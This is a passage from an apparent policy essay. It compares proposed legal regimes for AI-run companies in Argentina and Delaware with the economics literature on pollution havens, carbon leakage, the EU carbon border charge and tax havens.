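The bill also creates a form of DAO, whose members hold cryptographic tokens instead of shares. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that it needs a human legal representative, and a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. A human promoter has unlimited liability for the obligations the company takes on at its formation. This liability ends once the company is properly registered, so it protects early suppliers better than later customers.

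Several other terms would suit foreign founders. A company could have an electronic address instead of an office, and registries could not add conditions of their own. Owners could choose arbitration and foreign law for disputes about the company.

Other critics share Harari's concern about accountability. El Cronista, a business newspaper, asked who would pay if an AI committed fraud, and whether an AI could ever supply a company's starting capital without a human's money. According to The Next Web, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. His objection applies more to Milei's talk of non-human corporations than to the text, which makes the company a legal person and gives the agent no rights.

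Ricardo Nissen, a specialist in company law, told senators on August 11 that the old law needs changing but that the bill serves only to limit business owners' responsibility (Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*). At the same hearing, the lawyer and entrepreneur Sebastián Heredia Querro complained that Argentine founders leave the country because Delaware's law suits them better. On his account, the bill is partly an attempt to keep their companies in Argentina.

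On August 19, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, conceded that an automated company's management should include at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) treats this as the end of companies with no human involvement. Whether it is depends on the wording, which Bullrich had not yet settled. A "legal person" can be a company, and if that company could itself be automated, the requirement would not ensure any human involvement. Dutch law avoids this problem by passing a corporate director's liability on to the people who run that director. Bullrich also spoke of physical and human control, so the final text may avoid the problem too.

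The bill has moved slowly. Muñoz noted that the first Senate committee hearing, on June 24, ended without a committee report. After Bullrich's announcement, iProfesional expected no debate on the Senate floor before the second week of September, and the bill was still in committee in late August. A separate bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and DAOs. It would provide registration within 24 hours and a simplified form for foreign companies, though its title refers to human responsibility.

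### Delaware's draft

Delaware's proposal is narrower and much stricter. The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (June 2, 2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) inside a supervised trial. It would write AI delegation into company law by having an AI agent manage each AIC "without routine human supervision or intervention".

An AIC must have exactly one member. It dissolves if it has none, and one AIC cannot own another. These two rules rule out the ways to create an ownerless company that Bayern's argument suggested, at least at the level of the AIC itself. The member can be a Delaware company. During the trial it must be an entity, because individuals cannot apply.

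The member must keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". Among other things, the AIC's total assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum set by Delaware's secretary of state, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or near-cash assets. If the minimum were $250,000, an AIC with $1 million in debts would need more than $1.25 million in assets, including at least $250,000 in cash or near-cash assets. While the AIC is adequately capitalized, creditors can't hold the member liable merely because the AIC was the member's instrument. The member loses that protection if it uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or knowingly lets the AIC do business outside its stated purpose.

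The draft may undo much of the limited liability it offers. The member must add capital whenever the AIC falls below the required minimum, and creditors can enforce that duty. In the earlier machine-parts example, the company's agents ran up €3 million in bad orders against €1 million of investors' money. Read literally, the draft would require the member to contribute the missing €2 million plus the minimum capital. But it also makes the AIC solely responsible for its debts, and a court would have to reconcile the two provisions. The 20 investors would probably be safe either way, since they could own the AIC only through another company with limited liability. That company would have to show in its application that it, too, was adequately capitalised.

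American lawyers also have doubts. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would protect its owner. Jenkins himself asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. The Innovation Attorney points out that the agent's activity log could be used as evidence to defeat the owner's protection.

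Applicants must swear that they can technically shut the agent down. The secretary of state can suspend a trial at once and order the AIC dissolved. Delaware's criminal and consumer-protection laws still apply, as does liability for damages. Applicants may ask for exemptions from other Delaware laws and licences, but the agency responsible for a rule can refuse. The draft also presumes that an agent intended its actions and any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen, so a company accused of fraud couldn't simply reply that software has no intentions.

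Under the draft, anyone who does business with an AIC after receiving the required disclosures accepts Delaware's Court of Chancery as the only forum for disputes. Delaware law governs the AIC's contracts unless they provide otherwise, but another state's law may govern injury claims.

The trial would be useless to the boiler company, which could not sell to households even in Delaware. An AIC may test its service only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity and not an individual. That definition would also exclude the homeowner with the worthless roof report, whom Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez used to argue for the AIC. The exemptions cover only Delaware's own rules, because Delaware cannot waive a licence required by the Netherlands or California.

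An ordinary Delaware limited liability company whose owner quietly lets an agent run it would have more freedom than an AIC. It needs no minimum capital, activity log or permission, and it doesn't have to tell customers that an AI is in charge. A founder looking for weak rules would probably choose the ordinary company. The AIC would appeal more to a firm that wants legal certainty that an AI may be its manager, or an exemption from a particular Delaware rule.

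Each test could last up to 24 months of the 30-month trial. The records that participants submit would be confidential, although officials could share them with other regulators, including foreign ones. Quinn raises the exemption from Delaware's freedom-of-information law as the proposal's big transparency question. Officials would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, but the act would expire 36 months after it became law. If the last test ran to the end of the trial, the report would be due after the act had expired, unless legislators extended the act.

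As of November 19, nobody had introduced the draft in Delaware's legislature, according to Quinn. Jenkins expected it to be introduced in 2027. The bill would need a three-fifths vote in each house because it would impose a $1,000 annual tax on every AIC. The Innovation Attorney values Delaware's business of registering companies at more than $2 billion a year, and raises the question of whether legislators will make the AIC permanent before the courts have tested it.

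### Manus and the reach of the old home state

A firm that changes its legal domicile may still be subject to its former country's control. Manus, a start-up that makes a general-purpose AI agent, began in China and moved its registration to Singapore in 2025. Late that year, Meta agreed to buy it, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment, and in 2026 China had the purchase unwound.

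Moving to Singapore changed the law that governed Manus as a company, but a state that controls technology exports can still claim authority over a product because it was first built there. It can also pressure founders and investors who still have interests in the country. The case supports the view that AI firms cannot easily escape the states they depend on, though Manus had depended on its home state for talent and early research rather than chips.

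The Manus case is weaker evidence about delegation, because the dispute was over who could own Manus, not how much anyone let its agents do. China also has more power over its entrepreneurs than most governments, and it would have had no such claim on a company founded in Singapore by Singaporeans. Still, the three investors in the boiler company live in the Netherlands, so a Dutch rule on what residents may do through companies they control would apply to them wherever they registered the business.

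### Whether any of this makes a haven

Neither proposal has created a haven yet, because the new kinds of company were not available to foreigners in Delaware as of November, or in Argentina as of the last news about its bill. Argentina's bill is closer to being a haven in design because it imposes no trial period and lets an automated company deal with anyone. If Bullrich's amendment ends up requiring a human to be responsible for the agents, much of the difference from ordinary company law will disappear.

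Registrations by foreigners would be the first sign of a haven, and Argentina's would be fairly easy to count. The bill requires limited-liability and share companies to publish their owners' names, addresses and tax numbers. The public could consult each company's file for free, and automated companies would be identified as such in their names. If Argentina registered 2,000 automated companies in a year and 1,500 had European owners and customers, it would look very much like a haven, whereas if Argentines owned 1,800 and sold mainly to other Argentines, the law would be a domestic reform. The public files would contain no accounts, however, so researchers would need tax or payment data to separate working companies from empty ones, a familiar problem with shell companies used in tax planning.

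The public could learn less from Delaware's numbers. The public certificate would name the AIC's member, but during the trial that member would be an entity formed in Delaware. The application with details of the people behind it would be confidential.

A second sign would be that other states accept the company's privileges. The Delaware draft lets officials make agreements with foreign regulators that would allow trial participants to operate abroad. If the Dutch government signed one, AICs might escape some Dutch rules, but with Dutch consent rather than by evasion. Court decisions would be more revealing. The Innovation Attorney notes that scholars already ask whether courts in other states would honour an AIC's liability shield if one of their own residents sued. If a Dutch court ruled that Delaware law prevented an injured household from pursuing the owner, the domicile would have protected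 that owner from liability in the Netherlands.

The timing of registrations would help show whether a delegation limit had caused them. If a group of states began to require human directors, and over the next year their residents formed far more companies in Argentina and fewer at home, the limit would be the likely reason. Researchers would then have to check how the new companies dealt with customers. If a person still made every decision to refuse a refund in Rotterdam, as Dutch law required, the companies would have avoided only the rule about directors.

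## Whether strict rules drive activity abroad: pollution havens and carbon leakage

Economists have long tried to measure how much business moves abroad because of strict rules, and most of their evidence concerns pollution. A steelworks that has to clean its smoke has higher costs than a foreign rival that may pollute freely, just as an insurer that has to employ people to decide on refusals has higher costs than one that leaves them to AI agents. None of this research is about AI, but it shows what firms did when one country restricted an activity and others did not.

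### The effect and the hypothesis

In the early 1990s, critics of the North American Free Trade Agreement predicted that polluting factories would leave the United States and Canada for Mexico, taking jobs with them. In 1994, the economists Brian Copeland and Scott Taylor built a formal model of how this could happen. In *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, Taylor (2004) complained that researchers who tested the idea had sometimes confused two claims.

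The pollution haven effect is the claim that when a country tightens its environmental rules, it exports fewer goods whose production pollutes, or imports more of them. The pollution haven hypothesis is the stronger claim that when countries lower their trade barriers, polluting industries move from places with strict rules to places with lax ones.

In Copeland and Taylor's model, two countries differ only in the skills of their people. The more skilled country is richer, and richer people want a cleaner environment, so its government taxes pollution more heavily. That makes dirty goods relatively more expensive there than in the poorer country. Once the countries trade freely, the poorer one makes most of the dirty goods. Pollution rises there and falls in the richer country, and the world total goes up because the dirtiest industries now operate under the weakest rules.

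The model produces this result by leaving out every other reason to trade. A real smelter also needs ore, electricity, capital and engineers, and a rich country may have more of all four. Strict rules might reduce its smelting by a tenth and still leave it a large exporter of metal. The pollution haven effect would then be real even though the hypothesis was false, which is why Taylor calls the effect necessary but not sufficient for the hypothesis.

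The effect matters more to states considering a limit on AI delegation, because they need to know how much unsupervised work their own rule would push abroad. Whether most of the world's automated office work ends up in permissive countries is a separate question that also depends on who has chips and electricity.

### Why early studies found so little

A 1995 survey of the research concluded that environmental rules had not appreciably changed trade patterns. Some economists even found that industries with high pollution costs were leading exporters.

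In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, Levinson and Taylor (2008) showed how such results could arise even if strict rules did drive production away. They studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. On average, American net imports from Mexico were higher in industries that spent little on reducing pollution, while net imports from Canada were higher in industries that spent a lot. The likelier explanation is that Canada has the natural resources many dirty industries use and Mexico has plentiful labour for cleaner ones, not that dirty production was moving to the stricter of the two neighbours.

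These advantages change slowly, so Levinson and Taylor looked at changes within each industry instead. Net imports from both countries grew most in the industries whose pollution costs rose most.

Sector averages can also hide the effect. Suppose a sector consists of two industries of equal size, a clean one that spends 1% of its value added on pollution control and a dirty one that spends 5%, so the average is 3%. If the dirty industry moves abroad, the average falls to 1% while imports rise. A researcher with only sector-wide figures will see lower regulatory costs alongside higher imports, the opposite of the pattern a pollution haven effect should produce.

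Governments may regulate an industry less strictly if they worry about its foreign competitors. The strictest rules then fall on industries with little to fear from imports, so studies of those rules may understate leakage. Early evidence on delegation limits could mislead in the same way. If governments first restrict AI in courts, schools and hospitals, where most of the work has to stay in the country, they may find almost no leakage and wrongly expect the same for insurance.

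To correct for this, Levinson and Taylor needed something that raised an industry's pollution costs without otherwise affecting its trade. They used the location of its factories, which affects these costs because some American states regulate more strictly than others. That strictness depends partly on a state's income and the other polluters there. With this correction, a 1% increase in pollution costs raised net imports by about 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada, compared with 0.2% and 0.4% in the simpler comparison over time.

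For the average industry, the extra net imports equaled about 10% of the growth in trade over the period. The effect was probably much larger in some industries. In the 20 whose pollution costs rose fastest, the simpler estimate implies that regulation raised net imports from Canada by about $302 million a year per industry, roughly half the growth in two-way trade. Levinson and Taylor warn that an average response may not fit such extreme cases. Their geographic measures also fail a standard statistical test, so some of them may affect trade other than through pollution costs, though most of the alternatives they tried gave similar or larger results.

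### Industries that can move and industries that can't

In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) asked which industries respond to strict rules. They compared spending on pollution control with net imports (imports minus exports) in 382 American manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992. Across all the industries, a 20% increase in this spending was associated with a rise in net imports of less than 1%, and the relationship was statistically insignificant.

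They then tested three explanations for this weak average effect. One was that rich countries trade mostly with each other and have similar rules, so a stricter American rule gives most trading partners little advantage. The data supported this. Higher American pollution costs had no significant effect on trade with other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but increased net imports from countries outside it, where the effect was about five times as large as the overall average.

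Another explanation was that some industries can't easily move. Ederington and colleagues measured three obstacles:

- the cost of shipping the product
- the value of an industry's buildings and other structures relative to its sales
- the tendency of firms in an industry to cluster together, which suggests that they benefit from being neighbours.

Cement scores very high on the first two, because it is heavy for its price and a cement works is a large investment that can't be moved. By contrast, computing machines were among the cheapest goods to ship, and book publishers needed very little plant and equipment.

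| Type of industry | Rise in net imports when pollution costs rise by 1 percentage point | Effect of a 20% rise in pollution costs on net imports |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to move (top fifth on all three obstacles) | 0.2 points | just under 1% |
| Typical | 0.96 points | about 4% |
| Easy to move (bottom fifth on all three) | 1.5 points | about 6% |

The article's text describes these changes as decreases in net imports, but its coefficients show increases. The most mobile industries responded about eight times as strongly as the least mobile. Plant costs explained most of the difference, and they were the only one of the three obstacles that remained statistically significant when all three were tested together.

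The last explanation was that pollution control costs too little to matter, since it averaged about 1% of what firms spent on materials. If so, the dirtiest industries, which spend far more on it, should have responded most, but they seemed to respond less. Dirty industries tend to have expensive plants that are hard to move, and once Ederington and colleagues allowed for this, the difference in response between dirty and clean industries largely disappeared.

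Ederington and colleagues say that the intuition behind their results applies to any regulatory change. On their measures, the hypothetical Dutch insurer's claims department would be more mobile than any factory in their data, because it ships nothing, rents its servers and has six engineers. The figures in the table can't be extrapolated to it, because they describe industries that all had at least some plant and freight. But they suggest that an average across the whole economy would badly understate how strongly such a department responds to regulation.

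A cost that is small for a firm can also be large for one of its departments. Suppose the insurer refuses 150,000 of its million claims a year, and a person needs 12 minutes to decide each refusal, at €50 an hour. The Dutch rule would then cost €1.5 million a year. If the insurer pays out €1 billion in claims, that is only 0.15% of its payouts, too little to make it leave the Netherlands. But it is about three times the cost of running the agents, and the insurer can move the agents without moving anything else, whereas a business can seldom separate pollution control from its other operations so easily.

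### How carbon leaks

Carbon leakage is a special case of the same problem. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, so a climate policy that merely moves emissions elsewhere does not reduce warming. Most of the evidence comes from emissions trading systems, above all the European Union's, which began in 2005. The EU caps the total emissions of power stations, heavy industry and some transport, and firms need a permit for every tonne they emit. Firms can trade these permits, which gives carbon a price.

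Leakage happens fastest through competition. A European steelmaker that pays for its carbon emissions raises its prices, and a customer switches to a foreign mill that doesn't pay for carbon. Emissions rise abroad even though no company has relocated. The customer may itself be a regulated firm, such as a carmaker that now buys its steel from India.

Investment moves abroad more slowly. A steelmaker may keep its old furnace running in Europe but build the next one elsewhere, and a study of existing plants alone will miss that shift for years.

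The third channel is fuel prices. If Europe burns 100 million tonnes less coal, the world price of coal falls, and power stations in other countries buy more of it. If they burn an extra 15 million tonnes, the leakage rate is about 15%, even though no customer or factory has moved. This channel matters only when the regulated economies are large enough to affect the world price.

A large agreement to limit delegation to AI could have a similar side effect. If its members rented fewer chips, the rental price would fall and firms elsewhere could afford more AI agents. Restricting what may be sold in the member states would not prevent this.

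Leakage can also be negative, because firms that face a carbon price may invent cleaner methods that then spread to countries without one. A cheap and reliable way for one person to supervise many AI agents might spread in the same way.

### What models predict

Economists use models of trade and production to estimate leakage before a policy takes effect. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a systematic review, found that leakage rates across 25 modelling studies ranged from about −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%.

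The range is so wide partly because the studies model different policies. Each additional ten percentage points of world emissions that a scheme covered cut the predicted leakage rate by about 4.7 points. Chen and colleagues cite one model in which leakage through competition dropped from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's effort. Measures against leakage, such as a charge on imports, reduced the rate by about 9 points. Models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 points lower than narrower models, which often focus on energy or a few carbon-intensive sectors.

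The carbon price made hardly any difference to the predicted leakage rate. The rate is the increase in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home, so a higher price can increase emissions abroad without changing the rate if the cut at home grows in proportion.

Fuel markets can make leakage much worse. According to one American study in the review, leakage was about 42%, but the total might exceed 100% if it included the coal that the United States exported instead of burning and the extra gas produced worldwide.

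### What researchers observed

Chen and colleagues also pooled the studies that measured what happened after emissions trading began. The pooled results show whether trade, investment or emissions changed outside a scheme, but they are not leakage rates.

| Where leakage might appear | Studies pooled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | No significant effect |
| Emissions moved within a company | 4 | No significant effect overall, though some in China |
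| Investment | 4 | A significant shift to places outside the schemes |
| Electricity sold between American states | 4 | A small, significant rise in coal power outside the schemes, but an uncertain total |

*Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that companies stayed put. It uses the emissions of 1,122 multinationals, broken down by region, from 2007 to 2014. The EU's emissions trading system covered 261 of them. Multinationals should find it especially easy to shift production, since they already have sites in several countries. If the covered companies had done so, the share of their emissions from Europe should have fallen faster than it did for companies outside the system.

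The regulated companies cut their European emissions by roughly 9%, with no significant change in their emissions elsewhere. Even companies in sectors that the European Commission considered at high risk of leakage showed no shift abroad. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculate that up to about 14% of the European reductions could have leaked to the companies' own sites abroad without showing up in the data.

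That ceiling covers only leakage within companies. If a European steelmaker lost a customer to an unrelated Indian mill, the mill's emissions would not appear in the steelmaker's figures. In the earlier example of insurance claims, a third of the leakage took this form.

In *Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU*, a European Central Bank working paper, Böning, Di Nino and Folger (2023) compared emissions in 34 sectors across 44 countries and regions, inside and outside the EU, from 2000 to 2016. After 2005, emissions from the regulated sectors fell in the EU but rose elsewhere. They treat this divergence as evidence of leakage and say that the increase abroad more than offset the European cut.

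Emissions abroad could also have risen for other reasons. China was rapidly building steelworks and power stations in those years, mostly for its own use. Böning and colleagues allow for steady trends in each country and industry, but a boom in heavy industry that sped up after 2005 by coincidence would look like leakage. The rise outside the EU is statistically significant in only three of the four versions of their estimate. Their paper gives a reason to doubt that leakage was zero, but it doesn't establish how large it was.

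*Carbon leakage through supply chain adjustments* (Wang, 2025) comes closer to showing cause and effect by studying jumps in the carbon price that follow unexpected announcements by European regulators. These jumps have little to do with the state of the economy. After them, European industries bought more of their carbon-intensive inputs from eight emerging economies, including China and India. The share of these imports in all inputs rose by about 0.2 percentage points, peaked after two years and then declined. Wang did not measure the emissions involved. The decline suggests that some firms relied on foreign suppliers temporarily while they adapted at home.

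The evidence of movement is more consistent for investment. In *Environmental policy and investment location*, D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025) estimate how a country's carbon price affects the chance that a firm will build there. Firms are more likely to invest outside the EU's carbon-pricing system if their technology uses a lot of energy or they cannot easily switch to cleaner fuel. However, in their 2022 working paper, *Environmental Policy and Investment Location*, Galeotti and D'Arcangelo found that the total diverted investment was small. They concluded that it could not by itself justify the generous compensation that the EU gave firms for staying.

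Earlier work on German companies, cited by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, found that the system encouraged investment abroad mainly among a small group of firms with relatively little capital tied up in plant. This fits what Ederington and colleagues found in American trade. *The pollution haven effect and investment leakage*, however, examined the system's stricter phase, from 2013 to 2020, and found that polluting multinationals moved investment, and emissions with it, to places the system did not cover.

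These findings conflict less than they appear to. Companies with plants in Europe mostly kept them running, which explains the result for multinationals up to 2014. Some of the most mobile and most polluting firms built their next plant elsewhere, and more did so as the rules tightened. Leakage from the EU's system was probably well below 100% and concentrated in a minority of firms, but nobody has measured the total reliably.

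China's regional trial schemes priced carbon at an average of only about $5 a tonne, yet companies moved both investment and emissions to places the schemes did not cover. This was probably because they often had to move only to the next province, or to a sister company there. Switching an AI agent from a server in Frankfurt to one in Virginia is more like moving between provinces than building a steelworks overseas.

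### Why so little leaked, and whether AI would be different

Carbon prices were low for most of the period that researchers have studied. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report that the price of an EU permit fell from €24 a tonne in 2008 to €4 in 2013. At €4, a plant that emits a million tonnes a year would owe €4 million, which gives its owner little reason to abandon it. A delegation limit could also start at a low cost, for instance by requiring people to check one refusal in twenty, but a rule that a person must decide every refusal imposes its full cost from the first day.

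Most industrial firms didn't even pay the low price, because the EU gave them free permits. According to *Europe’s emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026), from the think tank Bruegel, free permits have covered over 90% of industrial emissions, and until 2012 carbon-intensive industries received more permits than they needed. At €20 a tonne, a steelworks that emits a million tonnes would owe €20 million, but if it gets 950,000 permits free, it pays €1 million. For every tonne it avoids, it can still sell a spare permit for €20, so in theory it has a reason to cut emissions but very little reason to leave. Bruegel argues that in practice the free permits weakened the incentive to cut emissions. Industrial emissions fell by less than 9% between 2013 and 2022, compared with nearly 30% in the energy sector.

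Governments could not copy this exactly for AI delegation. A free permit leaves the carbon price in place, whereas exempting an insurer from a rule on human decisions removes the rule for that insurer. The closest equivalent would be for governments to pay part of the reviewers' wages. In the example above, a subsidy of €1.2 million a year would leave the insurer with a cost of €300,000 and much less to gain by moving. Governments could afford this for a few kinds of decision, but not if the limit covered a large part of office work.

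The sunk cost of their plants kept many firms from moving. The owner of a blast furnace can't recover the money spent on it by leaving, so the owner keeps it running as long as it covers its running costs. An insurer that rents servers has no such investment to lose. The owner of the data centre does, but can rent the same chips to somebody else, so it has no reason to stop the insurer from leaving. Sunk costs would still matter for firms that build their own robots and warehouses.

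Transport costs protect makers of cement and other heavy goods, but for claims, translation, accounting or legal drafting they are close to zero.

Licensing makes it easier for regulators to control some services than steel imports. A foreign steelmaker can sell in Rotterdam without a licence, but insurers, banks, doctors and lawyers cannot. Work such as advertising or software needs no licence and, unlike steelmaking, isn't tied to an existing plant, so it is probably the most likely to move abroad.

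### The EU's carbon border charge

As the EU lowered its emissions cap, free permits became harder to defend. Neder (2026) explains in *A guide to the EU CBAM* that the EU created its carbon border adjustment mechanism to replace them as protection against competitors with lower carbon costs. The mechanism, a market-based rule that charges for carbon at the border, took full legal effect on January 1, 2026.

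Importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity must report how much carbon the producer emitted in making them, and buy a certificate for each tonne. The price follows that of EU permits. The first, for early 2026, was €75.36 a tonne, according to S&P Global (2026). If making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the full charge on 1,000 tonnes of steel would be:

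1,000 × 2 × €75.36 = €150,720

Importers will owe far less than this at first, because the charge rises as free permits disappear and reaches its full level in 2034. Importers start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027.

The EU also publishes default emission values for importers who can't get verified figures from a foreign factory. A market state could adapt this idea to AI. If a foreign insurer could not show that a person had decided on a refusal, the Dutch regulator would assume that an AI agent had. That would move the burden of proof from the regulator to the firm. But a firm could easily fake a log of human decisions, whereas an inspector can check a steelworks' emissions against the fuel it bought.

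The charge covers steel but not most products made from it, so a manufacturer could avoid it by importing a finished washing machine instead of the sheet metal. Böning and colleagues warned in 2023 that extending the permit system to more industries while charging only a short list of imports could increase leakage. According to CMS's *EU CBAM* (2026), the European Commission has proposed adding products that contain a lot of steel and aluminium from 2028. The Centre for European Reform objects in *Where extending the EU’s carbon border adjustment mechanism does – and does not – make sense* that extending the charge to finished goods risks turning a measure against leakage into protection for European industry. According to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement to strengthen the charge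 on December 1, 2026.

A rule on AI decisions would have the same boundary problem. If it covered refusals of insurance claims but not the software that ranks claims by how suspicious they look, an insurer could have AI agents abroad do the ranking and a clerk in Rotterdam approve whatever they recommended.

So far there is more evidence that the charge operates than that it prevents leakage. Argus Media's *CBAM 'successfully' in force since start of year* (2026) reports that importers declared 1.66 million tonnes of goods in the first six days of January, about 98% of it iron and steel. Analysts at S&P Global saw no strong sign that importers had rushed goods in before the deadline. Imports of steel and fertiliser dropped in the first week of the year and appeared to recover in the second. *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* (Das, 2026) reports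 that by October small Indian steel exporters were facing extra costs and weaker European demand. A working charge should have these effects, but demand for steel also falls for many other reasons.

### How to tell whether an industry leaks

European steel will soon offer a good test of whether carbon costs drive production abroad, because the border charge protects steelmakers at home but not, as Bruegel points out, in export markets. As its free permits run out, a European mill that sells the same steel in Germany and Egypt will face higher carbon costs on both, while its foreign rivals will pay for carbon only on what they sell in Germany. If carbon costs do drive production abroad, the mill should lose Egyptian customers while keeping most of its German ones. If it keeps both, competition is not moving much steel production abroad. Researchers would need to allow for new tariffs or export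 subsidies, which could distort the comparison.

To turn lost sales into a leakage rate, researchers would also need to know how clean the rivals are and how the mills at home cut their emissions. Suppose European mills lose 5 million tonnes of exports, which saves 7.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and save another 12.5 million by installing cleaner furnaces. Foreign mills make 4 million tonnes of the missing steel and emit 2.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each:

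(4 × 2.2) ÷ (7.5 + 12.5) = 44%

The leakage rate would be 117% for the lost exports alone, because the foreign mills are dirtier. The policy still reduces emissions overall, since most of the saving comes from mills that changed how they make steel without relocating.

Researchers would have to watch for a decade or more, because steelmakers seldom replace furnaces and their choice of site may not show up sooner. For AI agents, a year or two might be enough. If the Dutch rule covered refusals in home insurance but not in car insurance, and the same companies sold both, researchers could compare where each kind of claim was settled before and after the rule began. If foreign processing jumped only for home insurance, that would be strong evidence that the rule had caused it. Researchers would also have to count policies that households bought from foreign insurers instead, since claims on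 those policies would never appear in the Dutch companies' records.

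## How tax havens arose and how far they were curbed

Tax is a closer comparison than steel for AI agents that run on rented servers. Moving steel production abroad takes years, but a company can move its profits with a contract between two of its subsidiaries. Governments have also tried several ways of curbing tax havens since 2009, and economists have measured the effects of most of these.

### Where offshore finance came from

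Palan traces tax havens to a series of legal decisions that nobody planned as a system. In the late 1800s New Jersey needed money, so it rewrote its company law to attract fee-paying firms from other states. Delaware copied the idea in 1899. When New Jersey tightened its law in 1913, companies went to Delaware, and New Jersey never won the business back, even after it relaxed the law again.

In 1929 the House of Lords ruled that the Egyptian Delta Land and Investment Company, registered in London but run from Cairo, was not resident in Britain for tax purposes. A company could therefore be registered in Britain and owe no British tax on its business abroad. The same principle applied across much of the British Empire, and Bermuda, the Bahamas and later the Cayman Islands built an industry on it.

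*Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023) traces the business of hiding foreigners' wealth to Swiss banks in the 1920s. A Swiss law of 1934 then made it a crime for bankers to reveal a client's affairs, so foreign tax inspectors could not get this information from them.

The Eurodollar market, in which banks outside the United States take deposits and make loans in dollars, developed in London in the late 1950s. In 1957 the British government restricted the use of sterling to finance trade between foreigners, so London banks offered them dollars. The Bank of England left these deals largely unregulated if both customers were abroad, and American regulators had little authority over banks in London. American banks soon opened London branches to escape limits on the interest they could pay at home. Smaller American banks, which could not afford a London branch,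 booked their loans in the Bahamas or the Cayman Islands.

Some of the most important steps in the rise of tax havens happened in large, rich countries rather than on remote islands. British officials tolerated a lightly regulated market in London because it brought in business. A large country could create a haven for AI agents in much the same way, by deciding that its limits on delegation don't apply when the customers are foreign.

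### Why small, well-governed states become havens

*Which countries become tax havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2009) classifies roughly 15% of countries as tax havens, most of them small and affluent. They are also unusually well governed. For a typical country with under a million people, the paper estimates a 26% chance of being a haven if it is governed about as well as Brazil, and a 61% chance if it is governed as well as Portugal.

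Small states gain most from cutting tax rates because they have little tax revenue of their own to lose. Suppose a small country's companies earn $1 billion a year and it cuts its tax rate from 25% to 5%. It loses $200 million, but if the low rate attracts $10 billion of foreign companies' profits, it collects $500 million on those, for a net gain of $300 million. A large country whose companies earn $500 billion would lose $100 billion from the same cut. To recover that at 5%, it would have to attract $2 trillion of foreign profits, about twice what companies now shift to all the world's havens.

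Havens also earn revenue from fees. A trust in the Cayman Islands costs only $500 to register and $500 a year after that, but the offshore sector supplied 33% of the islands' tax revenue in 2020, according to Laffitte's *The Market for Tax Havens*.

Good government matters because clients have to trust the haven with their money. A low tax rate is little use to them if ministers might seize their accounts or judges might take bribes. Dharmapala and Hines find evidence of this among American firms, which respond much more strongly to low taxes in well-governed countries than elsewhere. They suggest that this is why badly governed countries seldom try to become havens.

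An insurer choosing where to run its AI claims agents would probably be just as selective. But small states might lose their advantage, because a state of any size could lift its limits on automation only for work done for foreigners and give up nothing at home. Large states also have most of the chips.

### How profits move while the work stays

A hypothetical German hearing-aid company has 3,000 employees, all in Germany, and makes €200 million a year in profit, on which it owes €60 million at a tax rate of 30%. It then sells its patents, at a low price, to a subsidiary in a haven that taxes profits at 5%. The subsidiary has two employees and charges the German company €150 million a year to use the patents.

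The same people still make the hearing aids in the same factory, but the German company's profit drops to €50 million and its German tax to €15 million. The subsidiary pays the haven €7.5 million in tax. Together they pay €22.5 million instead of €60 million. Germany loses €45 million, of which the haven receives a sixth and the company keeps the rest.

Companies can also overcharge or undercharge their foreign subsidiaries, or borrow from them at high interest. All these transactions are supposed to take place at the price two unrelated companies would agree on, but tax inspectors have trouble proving what that price is, particularly for a patent that nobody else has ever bought or licensed.

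Economists detect profit shifting by comparing profits with wages. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned companies booked about €8 million of profit for every €1 million they paid in wages, while local companies booked about €0.5 million. If foreign companies would have been as profitable as local ones without shifting, about €7.5 million of each €8 million was shifted in from other countries.

Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman used this method to estimate that multinationals shifted $616 billion in profits to havens in 2015. *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, extends the series and puts the figure for 2023 at $1,038 billion. That is 34% of the profits companies booked outside their home countries, compared with 36% in 2015 and 4% in 1975. Profit shifting cost governments the equivalent of 7.6% of the corporate tax they collected in 2023. Ireland received the most shifted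 profit ($184 billion), followed by the Netherlands ($164 billion), so the hypothetical Dutch insurer is itself based in a haven by this measure.

The small decline since 2015 is a recent finding. Alstadsæter and colleagues, using data up to 2022, found no discernible effect of the policies governments adopted after 2015. Gidron and colleagues now calculate that the share would have passed 40% if it had kept rising at its earlier pace, but they warn that the break in the trend doesn't prove that the policies caused it.

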